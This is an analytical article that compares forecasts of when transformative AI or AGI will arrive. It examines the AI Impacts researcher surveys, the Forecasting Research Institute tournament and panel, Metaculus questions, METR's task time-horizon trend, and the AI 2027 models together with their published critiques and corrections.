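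Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now have central estimates in the 2030s. Since METR's report, some people who built these models have come to expect earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the report a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner. Both updates respond to measurements of how much AI already helps researchers, and neither depends on an estimate for the brain.

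### The same forecasters, two answers

A model can give a date far from the one expected by the people who supplied its inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests. Among other things, they forecast how much the largest AI training run would cost and how fast image-recognition algorithms would improve. Hadshar and the institute later put these forecasts into the Direct Approach and changed little else in the model.

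| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
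| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The last two rows describe different events. Transformative AI arrives in the model when AI reaches human level on a transformative task, but in the direct question it arrives when the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. A person could consistently expect the first event by 2070 and doubt the second.

A third question helps to separate these doubts. Asked about AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or change the economy as profoundly, the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070 and the experts 25%. If explosive growth requires such AI, these answers imply that the chance of explosive growth once the AI exists is 3.75 / 13, or 29%, for the superforecasters and 16 / 25, or 64%, for the experts. These ratios are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The superforecasters therefore doubted that capable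 AI would cause explosive growth, while the experts thought it more likely than not. But the third question didn't ask about growth, so most of the drop from the model's 53% to the superforecasters' 13%, and from its 65% to the experts' 25%, must reflect disbelief in the model itself.

They had some reason for disbelief. The tournament's inputs don't include the model's most important number, the amount of compute required, so that stayed as Epoch AI had set it. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model instead, it gave about a 35% chance by 2070 and a median of about 2080. The 53% is therefore partly Epoch AI's opinion, and nobody in the tournament endorsed it.

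The superforecasters' direct answers also have problems. They gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Only 26% of them thought AI that could replace human labour was at least 50% likely by 2070, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072. These answers came from a survey after the tournament, with no reward for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to forecasting technology several decades ahead.

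Later events count against the low numbers. According to Crox, training compute has grown 3.6-fold a year. For spending to grow by only 6–11% a year, the price of computing would have had to fall by about 70% annually, but it fell much more slowly. Algorithms also improved faster than either group's range allowed. People who expected slow growth in spending and slow progress in algorithms would have found powerful AI unlikely, so their direct answers probably reflect the same mistake.

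The model is more trustworthy than the direct answers on when AI will be able to do the work, provided that somebody updates its growth rates and treats the compute requirement as uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Crox could find and correct an error in the model, which nobody can do with a 13% given without any working. The model doesn't cover when the economy will grow by 15% a year, because it stops when the AI is trained. The superforecasters' scepticism about the step from trained AI to that growth deserves serious consideration, but 3.75% is too low for anyone who thinks that AI able to replace human workers will probably exist well before 2070.

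## 2047, 2042 and 2050: dates from surveys of researchers and forecasters

The simplest way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive is to ask people. A survey can draw on thousands of people, whose separate mistakes may partly cancel out. In the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, one survey gave a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, and the next, a year later, gave 2042. An expert panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2050 for AGI.

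These years depend heavily on wording. Researchers' dates for when machines could do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and every occupation (full automation of labour) were 69 years apart in one survey and still 56 years apart in the next.

### Who answers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. For the first two surveys it wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals and sent about 20,000 invitations.

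| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns give the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. For occupations in 2016, that is the year of the survey plus the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The bottom row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published only in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old. (Portfolio gives 2059 for tasks in 2022, but Grace and colleagues describe 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result, which makes it 2060.)

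Most people AI Impacts invites don't reply. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who worry little about AI had ignored the 2023 survey and would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

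Most of Grace's evidence concerns the answers about human extinction rather than the dates. The clearest bias she found in the dates makes them too late. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If these researchers expect AI as soon as their employers do, a complete sample would give an earlier date.

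An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom shows how much the mix of respondents can affect the result. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The median date was 2040, and *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates. With fewer respondents from those groups, the median would probably have been later.

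### From three numbers to one year

AI Impacts asks respondents to match time spans with probabilities, not to name a single date. Half get what its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the fixed-probabilities version, and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years version and give the chance that the event happens within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations).

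To combine the two kinds of answer, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell shape that starts at zero, to each person's three numbers. It has only two adjustable constants, so it can match two of the numbers exactly but usually not the third. For example, a typical respondent might say 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after 53 years, close to the respondent's answer of 50.

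Other answers fit much worse. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

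For each future year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities, and the published date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher gives the event a 95% chance of happening by 2047 and another gives it 5%. The mean is 50%, so their combined date is 2047, even though they strongly disagree about whether the event will happen by then.

Averaging the years instead would not have worked, because a few people entered enormous numbers that would have largely determined the mean. For the time until the chance for tasks reached 50%, the median answer was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For occupations, the mean was about 784,000 years.

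Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability for each year, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
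| Both pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun puts the median date for occupations at 2110 instead of the published 2116. The pooled date of 2073 is as good a summary of what researchers think as 2047, but neither reflects a consensus. A quarter of the pooled respondents put the probability by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

The table also helps explain why the date for occupations moves so much between surveys. The curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, about half a percentage point per year, and then more than seven centuries to reach 80%. If every respondent became five percentage points less confident, the 50% date would move by at least a decade and probably by several. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date moved back by 26 years, while the date for tasks barely changed. It would be odd for researchers to change their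 minds about occupations but not about tasks, so most of the 26-year shift is probably noise.

The drop of 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is less likely to be chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who got the fixed-probabilities version and found p = 0.0052, so a difference that large would arise about once in 200 times if opinion had not changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The pool also grew from two venues to six, which may account for part of the drop. The change in venues does not affect the later move from 2047 to 2042, because AI Impacts used the same six both times.

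### Tasks against occupations, and years against probabilities

AI Impacts assigns the versions of each question at random, so its surveys double as experiments on wording. These are the median answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging:

| What respondents had to give | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
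| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In answers to questions about tasks, the chance reaches 50% after 20 years if people give the years and after 40 if they give the probabilities. That 20-year difference is larger than the change in the published date from 2022 to December 2024. Sarma and colleagues say such effects are usually 10 to 15 years.

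The same thing happens with narrower questions. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Changing "task" to "occupation" matters even more. Among respondents who supplied years, it moved the 50% date from 20 years away to 70. Both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the researchers' forecasts as a group are inconsistent.

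Differences in how the questions were asked may explain the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Respondents who got the question about occupations had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may have led them to set a higher bar for "all occupations" than people thinking about a list of tasks would. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still considers the reason for the gap unclear.

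Disruption to science can't plausibly explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose researchers believed there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. To put the chance that all occupations could be automated at only 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, they would have to expect severe and lasting disruption to science in a large share of futures. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

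The earlier of the two dates is also reported more often. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the earlier date, which is for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

### Round numbers and anchors

The answers behind these precise-looking years are mostly round numbers. For the two questions in the table above, Adamczewski lists the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the years that people supplied, 18 numbers in all. Sixteen are multiples of five (the exceptions are 2 and 7), compared with the three or four one would expect if people used all whole numbers equally. The year 2047 comes from averaging many curves, which is the only reason it isn't round.

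Respondents round the length of the wait, not the calendar year. A person who thinks high-level machine intelligence is "about 20 years away" would have meant 2036 in the first survey and 2044 in the latest. If everyone kept giving that answer out of habit, the date would move a year later every year. It has moved earlier instead, so researchers have changed their minds, even if they round their new answers.

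Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and it could explain part of the difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions. A person without a firm opinion may take 10, 20 and 40 years as a hint about the sensible range and spread the probabilities across it. To test this, AI Impacts could show one group 10, 20 and 40 years and another group 20, 50 and 100. If people are anchoring, the second group should give a lower probability for 20 years than the first.

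The survey invitations may also have anchored people's dates. Grace says that they link to earlier surveys, but that this did not alert people to questions about extinction, since the summary of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various levels of performance. However, anyone who followed the link could have read the old forecast before giving a new one. The effect cannot have been very strong, because the combined date from the 2023 survey was 14 years earlier than the one from 2016.

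### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

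Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 makes these dates earlier. An expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The expert's overall probability for 2050 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The lognormal distribution that starts in 2026 and gives 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 has a median of about 2057. This is the date to compare with AI Impacts' 2042, because Grace and colleagues did not ask people to assume that the event would happen this century.

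The panel's experts therefore expect AGI about 15 years later than the researchers in December 2024 expected high-level machine intelligence. This is surprising given the definitions. Being better than nine professionals in ten is demanding, but the panel's definition leaves out most physical work, while high-level machine intelligence includes all of it and must also be cheaper than people. The panel had also seen another 16 months of progress. One possible reason for the later date is that the panel was asked about occupations, and in AI Impacts' surveys questions about occupations get much later dates than questions about tasks. The panel wasn't asked about tasks, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the wording.

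The experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. So the experts put about 20 years between this milestone and a model that can beat strong professionals in every office job.

Nobody can look up whether AGI exists, so the institute settles the question by what the panelists themselves say. Panelists therefore have to predict each other's judgment as well as whether AGI will exist. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AGI will exist, and 90% sure that most panelists would recognise it, should answer 81%.

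An earlier question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed most nearly as in a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 30% chance would also answer about 23% if they expected 70% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 3%). Another forecaster could answer 23% while being sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism from a blogger called titotal.

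*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own answers and the other half to differences between experts. A reader who saw only one randomly chosen member's forecasts would miss the differences between experts and would think the future much more certain than the panel does.

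### Metaculus

Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and its users can change their forecasts at any time. In late July 2026 the median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. For the "first general AI system" it was October 2032, from about 1,900.

To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must also score at least 90% at working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where it could be either of two things, and match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Finally, it has to learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The other question requires a longer and harder Turing test, difficult exams in many subjects and in programming,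 and the robotic assembly of a complicated model car.

These conditions are far easier than doing every job, which explains most of the gap between 2028 and 2050. They are also much more exact, but exact rules can make a date depend on incidental details. For example, the SAT condition allows fewer than ten such exams in the system's training data, and a model trained on most of the web may break that rule however good it is at mathematics. Few AI companies have any reason to train a model without old exams or to stage a Loebner-style contest, so the question could stay open long after AI has the abilities it was meant to test.

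In August 2025 the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. Over the next eleven months it moved 16 months later, to August 2028. The passing of time alone could account for this, without any bad news for AI. Suppose the August 2025 forecast was a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 months and σ = 1. After eleven months without weakly general AI, and with no other news, its median moves to December 2027. With σ = 1.4 it moves to August 2028. The change could therefore mean only that the forecasters had been very unsure. It could also mean that they had read the rules more closely.

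Sarma and colleagues report that, over a longer period, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus's questions fell from 50 years to about five as of 2025, even for the question that requires robotics.

A looser definition brings the date even closer. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent is in the three-to-five-year group, which puts the date around 2029 to 2031. The poll is small and has no obvious safeguards against a skewed sample. Still, more than a fifth of its respondents think AGI already exists, while others in the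 same field expect it in the 2040s.

### What the answers measure

AI researchers know their own field, but much of it has little to do with when transformative AI will arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* points out that a lot of AI research aims to make computers do one specialized thing, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. Researchers who do this work can say which methods are improving, but to say when machines will be able to replace every surgeon and salesperson, they would also need to know about robotics, costs and the jobs themselves. Superforecasters are more practised at forecasting, but the 2022 tournament gave little sign that their skill carries over to AI.

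Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and points out that people who disagree this widely must mostly be wrong by a lot. She still thinks their guesses are worth having, because governments already bet on some date when they decide whether to regulate AI, and many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

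The best argument for combining guesses is that errors in different directions cancel. If each person's date is off by a typical amount s, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of c, the average of n people is off by about

s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 people in its latest survey, after removing people it had invited by mistake. Suppose s is 20 years. If the respondents' errors are unrelated, c is 0 and the average is off by about six months. If c is 0.25, the average is off by ten years, about the same as the average of four people whose errors are unrelated. Inviting another 20,000 people would barely help.

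Nobody knows the value of c, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. Researchers at the same conferences read the same papers, try the same chatbots and hear the same predictions from the heads of AI companies. A misleading impression, such as a chatbot that seems to understand more than it does, would push all of their dates the same way. The effects of wording also suggest shared errors, because a change in wording that moves the median by decades must move many people's dates in the same direction.

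The narrow band around AI Impacts' combined curve does not include this kind of error. Adamczewski explains that the band shows how much the curve would vary with another sample of researchers from the same population. A band holding 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models, which they call independent. The methods differ, but the people using them watched the same AI systems improve. That improvement was real evidence and people were right to respond to it, but three kinds of forecast moving together after ChatGPT should count as little more than one response to ChatGPT. The closeness of the superforecasters' 2047 to the researchers' 2047 from 2023 deserves even less weight, because the two groups were dating different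 events.

Asking people for their reasons would show more about how independent their forecasts are than asking more people for dates. Murphy and colleagues have collected 1.7 million words of explanation from their panel. If most of the experts who expect AGI late cite the same obstacle, a single discovery could change all of their forecasts, so the late dates would have narrower support than if the experts cited a dozen unrelated obstacles.

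## 2027: a date from the growing length of tasks that AI completes

Surveys collect beliefs about AI, while METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. That length has doubled about four times a year since 2024, and forecasters have extended the trend to estimate when AI will take over from programmers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any person by the end of that year.

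The 2027 date depends more on two guesses that go beyond METR's measurements than on the measurements themselves. A forecaster has to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, and whether each doubling in task length will take less time than the one before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took a person between one second and 16 hours. To time most of them, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

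An AI system then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is one half. In symbols,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. METR found that asking for 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter, which gives b = ln(4) / ln(5), or 0.86. A system with a 16-hour horizon would then perform like this:

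| Length of task for a person | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 38 minutes | 94% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR would need many more short tasks to measure 99% reliability properly.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and an AI system usually finishes several times faster. The system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

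The people who set the times also don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. When METR had such people fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result.

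### The series and its limits

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. These are some of the results:

| System | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
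| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours instead of 3.6. (In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.)

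The long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. There are also few tasks left that the best systems can't do. To find where a system's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which it often fails. Without enough of these, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve move it a long way. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of August, METR had added no newer system.

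The trend also covers only a small part of human work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the one that AI would need. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so starting from 16 hours in May 2026,

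doublings = log₂(2,000 / 16) = 7.0

Seven doublings at 89 days each take about 620 days, which gives a date of January 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other targets and for two slower rates.

| Horizon required | Doublings | 89 days each | Four months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 3.3 | February 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | January 2028 | September 2028 | February 2030 |
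| Three working years | 8.6 | June 2028 | March 2029 | December 2030 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | November 2028 | October 2029 | November 2031 |

Requiring AI to complete tasks that take three working years instead of one delays the date by 140 days at the fastest growth rate and 311 days at the slowest. The choice of growth rate matters more, because it moves the date for one-year tasks by about two years.

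Nobody knows which row to use. By METR's measure, the people it timed on its tasks have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they often fail at longer tasks. AI systems passed that level in 2025 without replacing programmers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in 2025 that there was an 80% chance that the required horizon was between one month and 1,200 years. The two ends of that range are 14 doublings apart, which would take 3.4 years at the fastest rate and more than seven at the slowest.

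The table also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. The trend has since sped up, but it is still hard to tell whether the pace changed once, in 2024, or whether doublings keep getting shorter.

### An earlier argument for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already argued for 2027 in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models grew about 3.2-fold each year, and that better algorithms had the same effect as another 3.2-fold increase. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year, or by 10,000 between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and thought another jump of that size could produce AI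 able to do an AI researcher's job. He also expected companies to turn chatbots into agents that could work on their own.

His growth rate has held up well, nearly matching the 10.7-fold a year that Crox later took from Epoch AI's data. His step from computing to ability is weak, because school ages are an analogy and give no reason to think that the next factor of 10,000 in computing leads from a student to a researcher. Time horizons at least replace the analogy with a measurement.

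### The two models behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tries to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do. The definition also requires that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

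Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland's time-horizon model started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They expected the next doubling to take about 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was about 1.5 working months. Lifland's was ten working years, because METR's tasks are much tidier than real ones. Both gave a 40–45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that, for a person, a two-month task is not much harder than a one-month task, while going from one day to two is a bigger step.

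These are the dates that follow from their central values, before any other adjustment:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 9.9 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | – | never | December 2028 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches any given length within 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. It therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, much as world population did in the 1960 formula.

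Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough. They subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release, and they also accounted for AI speeding up AI research along the way. They ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input from a range. Lifland's median date was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027.

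Their other model, to which Lifland gave more weight, deals directly with the gap between benchmarks and real work. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks used to score both people and AI systems. They expected AI to match the best human on these tasks, probably in 2026, and then listed what would still be missing. The table gives their median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, along with those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

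| Still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

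The forecasters expected AI to shorten these times by speeding up research, so their calendar dates come sooner than the totals suggest. The medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Writing down the gaps is useful because it shows exactly where the forecasters disagree. For example, FutureSearch's estimate of how long AI would take to learn to work without ready-made tests was three times Lifland's. But most of the numbers are guesses, and no benchmark existed to check them.

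### Why the title says 2027

When the forecasters allowed for everything the models left out, their median dates for the superhuman coder were 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2033 (FutureSearch). The year 2027 was instead the single most likely year in Lifland's version of the benchmark model. In his version of the time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026.

In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues confirmed that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's date had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, but they kept the story as it was. Keeping it is defensible, since a scenario has to happen in some year, but it made the forecast look earlier than most of them believed.

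### What critics found in the model

Lifland revised both models within five weeks, after comments from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmark model. The largest change was to account better for diminishing returns in software research, which alone added 13 months to the time-horizon forecast and eight to the benchmark forecast. The time-horizon forecast is not precise to the year, since improving one part of the calculation moved it by 13 months.

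The blogger titotal then published a long critique of the model and its code. One of its main criticisms was that the shrinking doublings make the result depend more on an assumption about the curve than on METR's data. If AI had had a horizon of 15 seconds in March 2025 instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 5.9 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would delay Lifland's date by more than two years, but with shrinking doublings the delay is less than four months. Lifland replies to this kind of test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that doublings have begun to shrink, since the case for shrinking is stronger for long tasks. That is reasonable, but it means relying on the forecaster's judgement for something the data were supposed to provide.

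AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also conceded that a graph the group had posted on Twitter did not show a typical path from its simulation, and that the dates at which AI would match the best human on RE-Bench didn't fit the dates implied by time horizons. The group agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench altogether. But it defended fitting a curve to the RE-Bench scores, even though this required guessing the highest possible score, because it thought that was better than fitting no curve.

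The group also withdrew one of its arguments that doubling times are shrinking. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign that the true trend was accelerating even more than METR's. The shorter delay is instead evidence that it was accelerating less. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and later models after one month, part of the apparent acceleration came from the shorter delay.

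In December 2025 the group disclosed a bug in the code. The simulation was supposed to increase the speed-up from AI gradually. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the halfway figure should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

but the code computed 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1), or 3.06. Progress in the simulation was therefore too fast in the middle, which made the median about nine months too early.

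Titotal was right that the model was fragile, and most of the corrections moved its dates later. But a bad calculation can still give roughly the right answer, so these flaws don't show that the superhuman coder is far away. Lifland had suspected hidden mistakes from the start and moved his own forecast to 2030, two years later than the model's. In August 2026 he thought 2030 had been the better estimate.

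### How the medians moved

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old calculation with its *AI Futures Model*. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, the model's central dates are May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

The press then widely reported 2034 as the new date for doomsday. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly gave it as a date for superintelligence, but compared it with a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. The first date is a model's central estimate, while the second is the year chosen for a story. In the same article, Kokotajlo gives his own date as "around 2030".

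The later dates are hard to compare unless each is given with the milestone it refers to. The "superhuman AI researcher" in the table is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2030 |
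| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 (previously early 2032) |
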